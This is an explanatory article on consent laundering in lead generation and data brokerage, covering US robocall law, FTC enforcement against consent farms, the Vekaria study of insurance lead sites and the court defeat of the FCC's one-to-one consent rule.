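# Consent Laundering: Judging Whether Permission Collected by Lead Generators, Data Brokers and Platforms Covers What Is Later Done With the Data

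## What consent laundering is and how to examine a consent chain

Consent laundering is the practice of treating permission that someone else obtained for a different purpose as if it covered the present use. The term is descriptive and has no legal definition. Examples include a telemarketer who buys phone numbers from a quote website, a data broker (a company that sells personal data about people it has no direct relationship with) that takes location records from an app, and an AI developer that trains a model on photographs people posted for their friends. Each can often show that a real person clicked to agree to something, so the dispute is over whether that agreement covers the later use.

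Suppose Maria wants cheaper car insurance. She fills in a form on a comparison website and presses a button beneath small print that permits calls from the site's "marketing partners". *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC* (2025), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, describes how such sites work. Software matches the consumer with companies, and the site sells them her details so that they can send automated calls and texts. Some of these records, known as leads, go to aggregators, who combine leads from many sites and resell them. Two weeks later, a debt consolidation firm calls Maria with a recorded message. Her name, number and car also appear in the database of a broker she has never heard of. When she complains, the debt firm sends her a copy of the form.

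The website is the collector, the party that dealt with Maria directly. The aggregator is an intermediary, which passes on her data and the claimed permission. The broker is also an intermediary, unless it uses the data itself. The debt firm is the downstream user, the party that acts on the data and permission. Together they make up a consent chain. A chain can branch widely. Vekaria's *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* shows quote-type forms whose data reached 82, 2,351 and 8,663 marketers. A chain can also be a single party, as when a platform trains its own model on its users' posts. The platform is then both collector and downstream user, and the question of purpose still arises.

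### Where the term comes from

The term "consent laundering" adapts "data laundering", an older phrase with a narrower meaning. Security Boulevard's *Data Laundering Poses Privacy, Security Risks* (2021) uses the older phrase to mean acquiring data illegally and running it through a legitimate business until it looks authentic. Schmid (2026), in *Al Capone's Storefront In The Digital Age*, similarly defines it as brokering unlawfully obtained data to conceal where it came from.

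Andy Baio, an American technologist and blogger, applied the phrase "data laundering" to AI in 2022. He argued that corporations escape accountability by leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies, in a passage highlighted by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022). In 2025 Ben Lee, chief legal officer of the discussion site Reddit, spoke of an "industrial-scale 'data laundering' economy" as his company sued the AI firm Perplexity and three data-scraping businesses. Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) also reports the reply of Oxylabs, one of the scrapers, that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it.

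Consent laundering differs from both uses because the permission is what gets laundered. Data laundering in the strict sense starts with a theft or some other unlawful taking, but Maria gave her number freely, and the website may have broken no law by storing it. Somewhere between her and the debt firm, permission to quote for car insurance turned into permission to sell debt consolidation. Lee's complaint was different again. He objected that Reddit's permission was missing, which is a separate question from whether the people who wrote the posts had given theirs.

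### Five questions to ask of any chain

Examining a consent chain means asking what the person saw, which companies the wording named, which uses it covered, whether the record is true, and whether the person can still withdraw. A downstream user that cannot answer all five questions is guessing about at least part of its permission.

What the person saw means the consent wording on the screen at the moment of agreement, including its size, its place on the page and anything behind a link. The privacy policy on the site today proves little about the form Maria used. Placement can decide a case. The Eleventh Circuit describes a 2022 enforcement action against Urth Access, which sought consent for calls on unrelated topics and then made robocalls about student loans. The list of more than 5,000 possible callers was on a secondary website.

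The next step is to check whether the consent names the company relying on it. "Marketing partners" identifies nobody, and Maria could not have worked out from it that a debt firm would call. But American courts have accepted some loose descriptions, such as "affiliates" in a hotel franchise contract, so vague naming weakens a claimed consent but does not always invalidate it.

*Consent verification monitoring* (2022) offers a test that a computer can run to check whether an existing consent covers a new use. It treats a consented purpose as a pair made up of a type of data and a recipient. The consent covers a new use only if the new pair falls within the old one, and any other use needs fresh consent. If Maria agreed to {phone number, car insurers}, a call from a particular car insurer passes. {Phone number, debt firms} fails because of the recipient, and {driving history, car insurers}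 fails because of the data. The test depends on the wording of the original consent, so a recipient class as broad as "partners" allows almost any later use. It also leaves out how long the consent lasts, although the full scope of a consent includes its parties, purposes, data and period.

A consent record can be complete and still false. Somebody may have typed in Maria's number as a joke, or a seller paid per lead may have invented the visit. In either case Maria did not consent, whatever wording and names the record contains.

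Consent is hardest to withdraw when the data has passed through several companies. In the Fifth Circuit's *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Inc* (2026), a customer sued his pest-control company over recorded calls about renewal inspections. The judges held that he had consented when he gave his mobile number, and they noted that he had never objected or asked the company to stop. That reasoning fits his case because he knew whom to tell. Maria can tell the debt firm to stop, but the transaction includes no way to pass her request back to the aggregator, and she does not know that the broker exists.

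### Three ways a consent fails

Sometimes the person never consented. Mondaq's *FTC Bans Lead Generator From Participating In Robocalls In $7 Million Settlement* reports a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought against the lead generator Response Tree. The complaint alleged that the company ran "consent farm" websites that misled people into giving their phone numbers, and falsified lead data. Buyers further down the chain may have believed that people had consented, but there was no consent to pass on.

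More often, the person did consent, but someone treats that consent as covering more than it does. This is consent laundering in the strict sense. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) calls it "improperly scoped consent": a company collects data for one purpose and uses it for another, and each sale to a third party makes it more likely that the new use falls outside what the person agreed to. Maria's debt call is an example.

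Consent that was valid when given may also no longer be reliable by the time someone uses it. Maria may have withdrawn it. An intermediary may have removed the wording from the file, so nobody can show what she accepted. Her old number may now belong to someone else, whom her consent does not cover. The FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, refers to a Reassigned Numbers Database that shows whether a number has been permanently disconnected.

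Each failure calls for different evidence. A claim that the person never agreed depends on proof of the visit, such as server logs. A scope dispute depends on the wording, and a withdrawal dispute mostly on dates. A perfect recording of Maria filling in the form would settle the first kind of dispute, but it does little for the debt firm because she agrees that she filled it in.

### What the law counts as consent

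The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans calls to mobile phones made with an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the caller has the recipient's "prior express consent", a phrase Congress did not define. For marketing calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires a signed written agreement, electronic signatures included, that clearly authorises "the seller" to make such calls to a stated number. The agreement must conspicuously disclose that signing is not a condition of buying anything. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2025) restored that definition after the Eleventh Circuit struck down a stricter one. Courts now interpret the statute without deferring to the agency. In the Eleventh Circuit, a person consents by stating "clearly and unmistakably", before the call, a willingness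 to receive it. The Fifth Circuit found no basis in the statute for requiring written consent, even for telemarketing, so spoken consent is enough there. The written-consent rule survives wherever courts have left it alone, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* points out, so Maria's position depends partly on where she sues.

Section 5 of the FTC Act works differently because it does not define consent. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so consent matters only as evidence of whether a practice was unfair or deceptive. Under its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC judges a practice from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The practice, or an omission, must also be likely to mislead and must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides (FTC, 2016). A form that promises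 insurance quotes and hides the resale to debt firms could fail that test even though Maria pressed the button. Unfairness, in PolicyRisk's summary, requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This test suits the far end of a chain, where people cannot avoid a company they have never heard of. For example, *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction* describes the FTC's unfairness case against Kochava, a broker of precise phone locations.

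Consent is one of several lawful bases for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(11), reproduced on the website Deceptive Design, defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of the person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. "Specific" ties the agreement to a stated purpose, and "informed" means that the person knows what that purpose is and who is asking. A person may withdraw consent at any time. Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery, required entrants to accept third-party advertising in order to play, which raises doubt about whether their consent was freely given. It also ticked a box agreeing to tracking for them in advance, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that this is not valid consent. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that US courts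 often treat continued use of a website as "implicit consent" to its terms, while the GDPR's requirement that consent be "unambiguous" rules out consent by inaction.

Under European law, a company may normally reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one, but fresh consent lifts this restriction. The law defines consent strictly, but that does not limit how much consent a company can ask for. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) reports that many companies use consent to get around the restriction, and that consumer organisations object because this makes modern data flows hard to follow.

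A copyright licence is a different permission from the consent of the person depicted, and often a different person gives it. If Maria's sister photographs her and uploads the picture, the sister owns the copyright and can license the image. A platform with that licence still lacks Maria's consent to the use of her face, and Maria's consent would not license the photograph. Debates about AI training tend to treat the two as one. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed practitioners and the public on whether companies may train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. The same discussion raises the separate problem that platforms claim their users' consent to AI uses when lay users are not fully aware of what they accepted.

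### Why an unexpected use can wrong someone who agreed

The best-developed account of why Maria can still object after pressing the button is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as "contextual integrity." Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set it out in 2004 and expanded it in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. The theory holds that people share information in a setting whose norms govern who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's symptom but may not tell the patient's employer, even in the same words. On this view, it was proper for Maria's number to go to car insurers but wrong for it to go to the debt firm, because the recipient and the terms had both changed. It would be wrong even if the number was not secret.

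*Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from autonomy. People typically share personal information with those they trust to use it correctly, and legitimate consent helps protect their control over their own lives. If they shared it because they trusted the recipient, that reason no longer applies when the data goes to a stranger. The privacy scholar Roger Clarke prefers a harsher word, "expropriation", for reuse beyond the aims the individual authorised.

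Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply where norms are not yet settled, as with comparison websites, which have had about thirty years to develop norms that doctors and patients worked out over centuries. A shopper who asks for quotes surely expects several insurers to ring, but it is unclear whether she expects a call from a home insurer or from a lender offering to finance the premium. The theory allows a new flow of data to displace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better, which leaves room for judgment and legal dispute.

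The opposing view also starts from autonomy. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for the way consent makes lawful what would otherwise be a wrong. On this view, an adult who may sign a mortgage may also agree to sales calls from strangers, and a regulator who insists she cannot have meant it overrides her choice. In 2023 the FCC tried to require that marketing calls be "logically and topically associated" with the interaction that prompted the consent, a standard close to contextual integrity. It argued that nobody can be presumed to invite robocalls from companies with no connection to the website. The Eleventh Circuit answered that a presumption about consumers in general is not evidence of what a particular consumer agreed to. Judges asked the FCC's lawyer about a consumer who ticks boxes for three mortgage companies and a fourth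 for a home repair business. The lawyer conceded that, without the rule, the statute would let her consent to the repair firm's calls.

That is a strong argument for a fourth box but a much weaker one for Maria, who had one button and a phrase that named nobody. The two camps disagree more about how often a click amounts to clear agreement than about whether clear agreement is binding, and the evidence on clicking does not favour the companies. *Real Risks of Fake Data* describes people overwhelmed by opaque, all-encompassing terms, and *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction* says most consumers feel they have no choice but to accept.

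Solove takes a middle position. He would accept that most privacy consent is partly a fiction, let it authorise only limited uses that remain open to challenge, and hold companies to people's reasonable expectations whatever the small print allows. Under this approach, Maria's click would let the website get her insurance quotes, but the debt firm would have very little basis for relying on it.

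## What people agree to on quote and lead-generation websites

Maria very likely found the form through a search. Companies that run quote sites buy search adverts and design their pages to rank well, so their links often appear above the insurers' own. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against MediaAlpha, a Los Angeles company that sells insurance leads, includes a Google search from April 2024 for "aca insurance", meaning cover under the Affordable Care Act. MediaAlpha's advert for Obamacare-Plans.com came first, four places above HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace that offers this cover. The FTC says Google text adverts have brought more than 18 million clicks to two of the company's sites since 2018.

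### From the search advert to the aged lead

The first page of a quote form usually has one box, for a ZIP code, and a button such as "See Plans and Prices". Later pages ask for progressively more information, including date of birth, pregnancy, smoking, household income and health conditions ranging from depression to HIV. The phone number usually comes last. On one MediaAlpha site in November 2024, the final screen displayed "99% complete" and "your quote is ready!" above the boxes for email and phone. Visitors who quit at that point have wasted their time, so the order of the questions probably persuades some of them to finish.

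The consent wording sits beside the last button. A visitor who pressed "See My Options" on that MediaAlpha screen confirmed that she was at least 18, accepted the terms of use and privacy policy, and supplied an electronic signature. She also let the company share her answers, including health information, with its marketing partners. She authorised calls and messages from QuoteLab, MediaAlpha's operating subsidiary, and from the health insurer Kaiser Permanente or any company in a "network of advertisers", including callers acting for those companies. They could use live agents, automatic diallers, recorded or artificial voices, texts and emails, even if her number was on the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list of people who do not want telemarketing.

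The consent text is carefully drafted and includes the formal elements in the FCC's definition of written consent. It is weakest in identifying who may call. The advertisers' names were behind a link, and the FTC alleged that such lists often ended in links to more names, so that one click could cover thousands of companies.

Pressing the button also starts a sale of the visitor's data. Vekaria and colleagues describe the usual method, which the trade calls "ping-post". The site or an exchange first sends possible buyers a partial record, the ping, which may give a location and a health condition but no name. Buyers bid, and the winner pays for the post, the full record with name and contact details. The losing bidders cannot call the person, but they have learned that someone in a given area with a given condition is shopping for insurance.

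Sellers offer leads as "exclusive" to one buyer or "shared" among several. MediaAlpha also sells live calls. It robocalls visitors itself and transfers those who answer to a buyer, in some cases for more than $100.

Aged Lead Store, a broker, charges up to $2 for a lead between 3 and 30 days old, up to $1 until day 85, and up to 40 cents for the rest of the year. The price falls because shoppers lose interest, but their permission continues, at least on paper, since wording like MediaAlpha's has no expiry date. A caller who buys a 40-cent lead may reach someone who bought insurance eleven months ago.

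### Following 105 forms

Vekaria and three colleagues were the first to trace this market from the form to the phone call. They searched Google for 25 health insurance phrases, sorted the results by hand and kept 105 US lead-generation sites. For each site they created a fictional shopper with its own name, address, email account and phone number. A program filled in the forms and recorded everything the browser sent, and the researchers then logged calls, texts and emails for 60 days. They had also monitored the phone numbers for the previous 30 days, when all 105 together received fewer than 15 calls. This baseline matters because the researchers never answered the calls and so cannot say what any caller was selling.

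The paper's introduction reports 6,819 calls from 1,053 numbers in this first round, with up to 593 calls to a single profile. Its results section reports 8,214 calls from 1,240 numbers, and the paper does not explain the difference. It also gives an average of 281 calls per line, which fits neither total. Even the higher total comes to only about 100 calls for each of the 78% of lines that rang. The calls clearly numbered in the thousands, but the exact figures are unreliable.

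Half of the first calls came within two minutes of submission and four-fifths within 24 minutes. About 59% of calls showed the recipient's own area code, which makes people more likely to answer. Florida limits telemarketers to three calls in 24 hours on the same subject, but 22% of the pairings of a caller with a Florida profile involved more than three. Texts were less common than calls, at 674, and only 14% included opt-out instructions.

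The data also went to companies that never called. The paper's introduction puts the number of third parties receiving personal details at 73, but its results section puts it at 99. Many were advertising and analytics firms, which received the details partly because of bad design. On 70% of the sites, the page's web address included what the visitor had typed, and tracking scripts pick up that address. The most common recipients were TrustedForm, on 76% of sites, and LeadiD, on 62%. Both record visits so that a buyer can later show a consent certificate. TrustedForm's script captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions before submission on 59 sites, and LeadiD's did so on 53. On those sites, a visitor's details were sent even if she read the small print and closed the tab without submitting the form.

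The researchers then opened buyer accounts with QuoteWizard, which sells leads from its own site, with the exchange NextGen Leads, and with Aged Lead Store. None of the three asked them to prove that they ran a legitimate business. Some platforms required a driving licence or Social Security number, but only to set up billing. On QuoteWizard, the researchers set the search radius around one of their invented shoppers, started filling in her form, and bought her record for $4 before they had finished. Across all their purchases, they bought 396 leads, most of them records of real people.

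That purchase shows that the partner list is incomplete. The platforms do not add individual buyers to the list that consumers see, so the researchers held the names, birth dates and phone numbers of people who could not have found the researchers listed on any page. The partner lists in Vekaria's conference slides include as many as 8,663 marketers, and the researchers think the true number of recipients is far higher.

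Some of the data the researchers bought was made up. QuoteWizard's form didn't ask for height or weight, yet its leads included both, and about 80% of them listed the same figures, 65 inches and 175 pounds. The lead for a shopper the researchers had invented also listed those figures, which were wrong, though the rest of her record was accurate. All 200 records from Aged Lead Store shared one height and one weight, and all listed the person as married. An insurance agent who used such a record to quote a premium would be relying on details the shopper never supplied, and her consent to share "the information you provided" cannot cover them.

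### Did opting out help?

To test opting out, the researchers created a second set of 105 profiles, submitted all the forms on one day, and randomly split the profiles into three groups. On the fourth day, they phoned the numbers listed on the websites and joined the Do Not Call Registry for one group. For another, they emailed opt-out requests and clicked unsubscribe links. They took no action for the third group, the control. Together, the 105 profiles received 6,802 calls from 1,439 numbers over the study's 60 days.

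The safest reading of the study by Vekaria and colleagues is that opting out by phone made no reliably detectable difference to calls. They conclude that it helps most, because only the phone group showed a statistically significant downward trend in calls. But that group's average call volume was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, and under the formula they give, its calls had fallen by about five a day less than the control group's by the last week. Email opt-outs did no better at stopping email, since messages also tailed off in the control group, and some kept arriving after the ten days US law gives senders to act on an opt-out.

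Calls rose again in every group after about 30 days. The researchers suspect that the numbers were resold to buyers who did not know about the requests to stop. Their test may understate how much a determined person can reduce calls and texts, because they could not reply STOP to texts and never asked a live caller to take them off a list. But 783 of the complaints they collected from the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that publishes consumer complaints, describe phone-based opt-outs as useless, and 176 mention marketers getting round a block by calling from a new number. These complaints overrepresent people for whom opting out or blocking failed.

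The study covers only health insurance, where leads are among the most valuable, so people shopping for car or home insurance may get fewer calls. Its shoppers were also invented. They never answered the phone or said they had already bought a policy, so automatic diallers were likely to keep calling. A real Maria might get fewer calls from each company than these profiles did, but there is less reason to think that fewer companies would call her.

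### Consent farms

The FTC uses "consent farm" for a site that purports to collect a person's agreement to marketing from dozens or even hundreds of third parties with one click. The agency's fullest account of how one works is its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023) against Fluent, a New York company with thousands of such sites. Adverts from Fluent and the marketers it paid offered $1,000 gift cards or job interviews. Fewer than 1% of people completed the steps for a reward, and the jobs often did not exist.

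Visitors first answered a "survey" that included a question about whether they or a relative had a history of cancer. Under the fine print above the answer buttons, any answer let a law firm and unnamed third parties autodial them about the heartburn drug Zantac. Visitors later saw a screen with a picture of a gift card, their name and number already filled in, and a large green button marked "I CONFIRM". According to small grey text, ticking the box also meant agreeing to recorded sales calls from "marketing partners". A link led to an alphabetical list of partners that could run to hundreds of names, with a note that a "select group" of them might call, so even a visitor who read everything could not tell which ones would.

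Fluent sold more than 620 million leads in 2018 and 2019 for $93.4 million. Its settlement banned it from making robocalls, required it to delete all the consumer data it had collected, and imposed a $2.5 million civil penalty. The penalty was less than 3% of that revenue, so the ban and the deletion requirement were probably the heavier burden.

Fluent's best defence came from its general counsel, testifying in a private class action. Asked whether the company had tested whether people knew what they were agreeing to, he asked which element of the TCPA requires awareness, and added that people who are unaware should be aware. This is a real legal argument, because signatures bind people who have not read the page, and commerce would be difficult if they did not. But the consent wording still has to be conspicuous, and Fluent had surrounded it with distractions.

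The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule also requires a person's written agreement to hear from a specific seller before that seller can make recorded sales calls to them. The FTC reads this as requiring the seller to get the agreement directly from the person. On that reading, a lead generator cannot collect consent for another company's robocalls, even with an honest form. Fluent settled, so its case did not test this reading in court. The FCC's one-to-one rule, which would have limited each consent to a single seller, was a separate attempt under the TCPA.

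Companies that use the leads have not avoided penalties by relying on consent collected through the form. In the same 2023 sweep, the FTC charged Viceroy Media, which ran job-listing sites as consent farms, and Yodel Technologies, a telemarketer that made more than 14 million calls to leads from Viceroy. Yodel and its owner accepted a ban from telemarketing and a $1 million penalty, part of which was suspended.

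MediaAlpha is a harder case than Fluent because its visitors did want insurance. The FTC objected to what they got. Visitors who pressed the last button saw no plans or prices, only adverts from the company's buyers, many of which led to another form. Some of the telemarketers who bought the leads sold plans that paid a fixed sum, such as $1,000 for each day in hospital, although a three-day stay costs around $30,000 on average. Others sold identity-theft protection or debt relief, so Maria's caller is a plausible example.

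The FTC quotes internal messages in which a manager at the company wanted the notice that it was not a government site to be "barely legible". Another manager, who had accidentally entered her real phone number while testing a form, told colleagues that "the unthinkable happened", and a director responsible for compliance joked that she should get a new number. Their reactions suggest they did not think the calls were what visitors had asked for.

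MediaAlpha sold about 119 million leads in 2024. In an August 2025 settlement with the FTC, it agreed to pay $45 million that the agency will use for refunds, hand over domains such as ObamacarePlans.com, and obtain "express informed consent" before it collects, sells or discloses any personal information. No court has ruled on the FTC's allegations.

The following January the agency acted against buyers of similar leads. A federal court in Florida temporarily halted Top Healthcare Options and 11 related defendants, whom the FTC accuses of selling limited medical plans as full insurance. The FTC says their customers had entered their details on sites that advertised "Obamacare" cover but existed to supply telemarketers with leads. The case is more about the sales pitch than the consent, but it shows the harm that can follow from a misleading form. People who believed they were insured faced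 thousands of dollars in medical bills.

### When nobody agreed at all

Response Tree, a lead generator that the FTC accused of falsifying data, ran more than 50 websites. On one of them, PatriotRefi.com, people pressed "GET YOUR FAST FREE QUOTE" for a mortgage refinancing. The FTC alleged that many or all of them never received a quote. At its peak, the company offered an average of 10,000 fresh leads a day. It also sold leads from websites that did not yet exist and put the sites up afterwards, according to *2024 and the FTC Comes Out Swinging* (2024), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog for telemarketing lawyers. No visitor could have agreed to anything on those sites when the leads were sold. A $7 million judgment against Response Tree and its president is suspended because they cannot pay it.

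The clearest example of invented agreement is a 2017 campaign, funded by broadband companies, to gather public comments supporting the FCC's proposed repeal of its net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The campaign hired lead generators to sign people up alongside their usual offers. In 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James found that the lead generators had made up people's agreement. About 8.5 million fake comments reached the FCC, many in the names of real people without their knowledge. Three lead generators, including Fluent, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had known of the fraud.

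A buyer cannot detect this kind of fraud by reading the form, which may be perfectly good.

### The case for comparison sites

Lead sellers can reasonably defend some of this. Insurers quote different prices for the same person, and filling in one form is quicker than filling in ten. A small agency that cannot afford national advertising can buy a few leads and compete. Anyone who enters a phone number on a quote page must expect a call, and for many kinds of cover a licensed agent has to ask further questions anyway.

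Vekaria's data give this view some support. About a fifth of the test lines never rang in 60 days, so some sites evidently do not share their visitors' details widely. Of the callers, 42% rang only once. Much of the misery comes from the number of companies calling, each of which may be behaving acceptably by its own standards.

But the argument justifies several quotes from insurers, not contact from 8,663 marketers or offers of debt relief. One person wrote to MediaAlpha that they had "merely wanted one general quote ON the website" and instead faced 50 salespeople. Shared leads make this worse because each buyer has a reason to call first and often. MediaAlpha conceded in its own notes that visitors could end up "feeling bombarded", and one of its buyers suggested warning people about calls before they gave their contact details.

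The business does not obviously depend on selling each person's details many times. The researchers paid about $2.80 each for exclusive leads on NextGen and about $5.60 each for shared ones on QuoteWizard. The comparison is rough because the NextGen leads were mostly off-peak and discounted. Still, there is already a market for leads sold to only one buyer, at prices small agencies can afford.

### What to check on a form

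A reviewer should look at the form on a phone, where most people see it. Between 80 and 85% of visits to Fluent's sites came from mobile devices, on which visitors had to scroll down to see the links to the terms. The reviewer should then follow the route the person took to the form, starting with the advert. Under the FTC's guidance to the industry after MediaAlpha, a lead generator may not mislead people about who it is, how it will use their information or what they will get for it.

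- Press the last button. If the page promised quotes, there should be quotes, and another form does not count.
- Compare the label on the button with the wording beside it. "See My Quotes" is a poor description of a signature that permits recorded calls.
- Open the partner list and any further list linked at the bottom of it. Find the company that wants to rely on the consent, in the version that was live on the day.
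- Set the data in the lead against the boxes on the form. Any field without a box came from somewhere else, or from nowhere.
- Check that the website was running on the date of the lead.
- Try the opt-out. In the Vekaria study, 10 of the 105 sites listed email addresses that did not work and 7 gave none.

A buyer should immediately be suspicious of a site that offers a prize unrelated to the product, has a domain name that sounds like a government office, counts down to a deadline that does not exist, or uses a box that asks the visitor to "confirm" details and also counts as consent to calls. A survey in which every answer permits a call is worse than any of these, because the visitor cannot continue without consenting.

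Venable's *FTC Settlements with Lead Generators Offer Roadmap for Consumer Consent* (2023), a law firm's summary for the trade, lists due diligence on the publishers who supply leads, and continued monitoring of them, among the duties under one settlement. The cheapest way to monitor them is the one the researchers used, which is to fill in the form with a new phone number and record who calls, how soon and what they are selling. The results apply only to the form as it was when tested, and a site can change its wording or its buyers overnight, so the test is worth repeating for as long as the leads keep coming.

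## Which companies a consent covers: one-to-one rules and their defeat in US courts

In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule to stop companies from using partner lists as permission for robocalls. Under the rule, known as one-to-one consent, a person could agree to automated marketing calls from only one company at a time. Lead sellers challenged it in court and won before it took effect. American law on which companies a consent covers therefore comes mostly from judges, who ask what the person clearly agreed to, and their answers differ by region. The US Medicare programme and the GDPR go further and require companies to name the recipients.

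### The rule of December 2023

The FCC made the change by rewriting its 2012 definition of written consent for marketing robocalls. Under the new wording, published in the FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024), a signed agreement could authorise "no more than one identified seller". The calls and texts also had to be "logically and topically associated" with the subject of the website where the consumer gave consent. In the FCC's example, a shopper who consents on a car loan comparison site has not agreed to robocalls about loan consolidation.

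Each requirement would have blocked something the other allowed. Under the first alone, Maria could have validly consented to calls from the debt firm by ticking a separate box on her car insurance page. The second alone would still have let three hundred car insurers robocall her after she clicked one button.

Comparison sites could comply by showing a list with a checkbox beside each seller, sending the visitor to the seller's own page, or matching her with one or two companies first and then asking for her consent to each. The FCC gave them until 27 January 2025.

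The rule restricted less than the debate about it suggested. Lead sellers could still sell names and numbers, and buyers could still email, write or have a person call without an automatic dialler. The Supreme Court had also narrowed the definition of an automatic dialler in 2021, holding in *Facebook v. Duguid* that it covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that works through a bought list of leads usually doesn't qualify. In practice the rule would have most affected calls that use recorded or artificial voices, such as the message the debt firm played to Maria.

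### What the FCC and consumer groups put on the record

The FCC's central claim was that people who click to consent do not know which companies they are allowing to contact them. It argued this at length in its April 2024 brief, *Respondent Federal Communications Commission's Opposition to Motion for Stay Pending Review*. One insurance company's website listed 8,423 entities on a linked page. Other sites had 2,247 partners, or "over 2000". Attorneys general from 28 states reported that a single request for an insurance quote could expose a person to thousands upon thousands of robocalls and texts. Eleven consumer organisations told the Commission that the resale of leads contributes significantly to illegal calling.

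The FCC also wrote in its order that one caller cannot sell consent to another, because the consumer must give it to the seller the call is made for. That is the closest any American regulator has come to prohibiting consent laundering outright. The court later vacated that part of the order, but the older principle behind it, that the caller has to prove consent and cannot leave the proof to the lead generator, survives.

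This evidence shows convincingly that very long lists existed, but it is much weaker on how many calls they caused. The FCC put the harm from unwanted and illegal calls at $13.5 billion a year or more. That figure covers calls from every source, and the Commission did not estimate the lead sellers' share. It argued that removing even a small share of the harm would be worth the cost, which is reasonable, since one per cent would be $135 million. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), a non-profit that led the campaign for the rule, says the rule would have eliminated billions of unwanted robocalls each month. Nobody had the data to support a figure like that, and fraudsters who invent consent would have ignored the rule.

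### What the sellers put on the record

The industry's best argument was that one-to-one consent would favor well-known companies. A person looking at forty boxes will probably tick the names she has seen on television, so a regional lender that could have called her under a shared list may get no consent at all. Mortgage lead providers said in National Mortgage Professional's *FCC Adopts New Rules To Close The 'Lead Generator Loophole'* (2024) that the change would "wipe out" a number of small and mid-tier firms. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small firms, warned the FCC of significantly higher costs for companies that buy and sell leads. Simington (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, approved everything in the FCC's order except its approach to one-to-one consent.

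The FCC replied that neither the Office of Advocacy nor anyone else had supplied figures, but it accepted that separate consents take more labour and administration than a blanket one. It also pointed out that small businesses receive robocalls too, and cannot ignore unknown numbers because any call might be from a customer.

Some figures were filed later, in the court case. The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a group of more than twenty lead generators, insurers and others, submitted a declaration from a lead generator who said he had already lost several clients because of the rule. A declarant from an insurance marketer described how much its stock of shared leads would fall in value. The estimates of compliance cost are under seal. The FCC answered that the leads could still be used for live calls, and that the marketer had not explained how much of its income depended on robocalling.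 The FCC's criticism was fair, because the industry could have measured the loss.

As a compromise, the coalition also proposed keeping the partner lists but disclosing them more openly. The FCC rejected this because better disclosure would not give people enough control or prevent the "daisy-chaining of consents" from one company to the next.

### How the Eleventh Circuit struck the rule down

In *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the coalition argued that the FCC had exceeded its powers, that the rule restricted speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that the evidence for it was inadequate. The Eleventh Circuit ruled only on the first argument and vacated both parts of the rule on 24 January 2025.

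A change in the law during the case hurt the FCC. In its April 2024 brief, the FCC argued that the court should uphold an agency's rule unless it was "arbitrary, capricious, or manifestly contrary to the statute", the test from the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision. Ten weeks later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and whether an agency has stayed within it.

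The panel started with the text of the TCPA, which lets the FCC "prescribe regulations to implement" the ban on robocalls without prior express consent. Citing the Oxford English Dictionary, the judges reasoned that to implement a law is to carry it into effect, and that changing what the law requires is not implementing it. They wrote that Congress asked for "prior express consent", not "prior express consent" plus.

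The next step was to settle what that phrase means. The Eleventh Circuit had already held that Congress borrowed the common-law idea of consent, which is the source of the court's "clearly and unmistakably" standard. Whether someone has met that standard depends heavily on the facts.

One-to-one consent failed this test because it excluded some ordinary cases of consent. A customer who wants to hear from two banks and ticks one box reading "I agree to robocalls from Bank A and Bank B" has consented to calls from both, but her agreement would not have counted under the rule. The FCC's own brief conceded that a consumer might sometimes give willing, informed agreement to calls from "multiple named intermediaries". The court also cited earlier rulings in which one agreement covered several callers. The best known is *Gorss Motels v. Safemark Systems*, a hotel franchise case about faxes from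 "affiliates".

The court struck down the topical restriction for the same reason. The rule would have voided a car loan shopper's consent to calls about loan consolidation, even if she had ticked a separate box asking for them. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyer had conceded a similar point about a home repair firm. The judges added that nobody could tell what "logically and topically associated" meant beyond the FCC's single example, because the Commission had refused to define the phrase and had relied on callers to avoid borderline cases.

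The FCC fell back on the argument that the rule was good policy. The judges replied that policy cannot override clear text.

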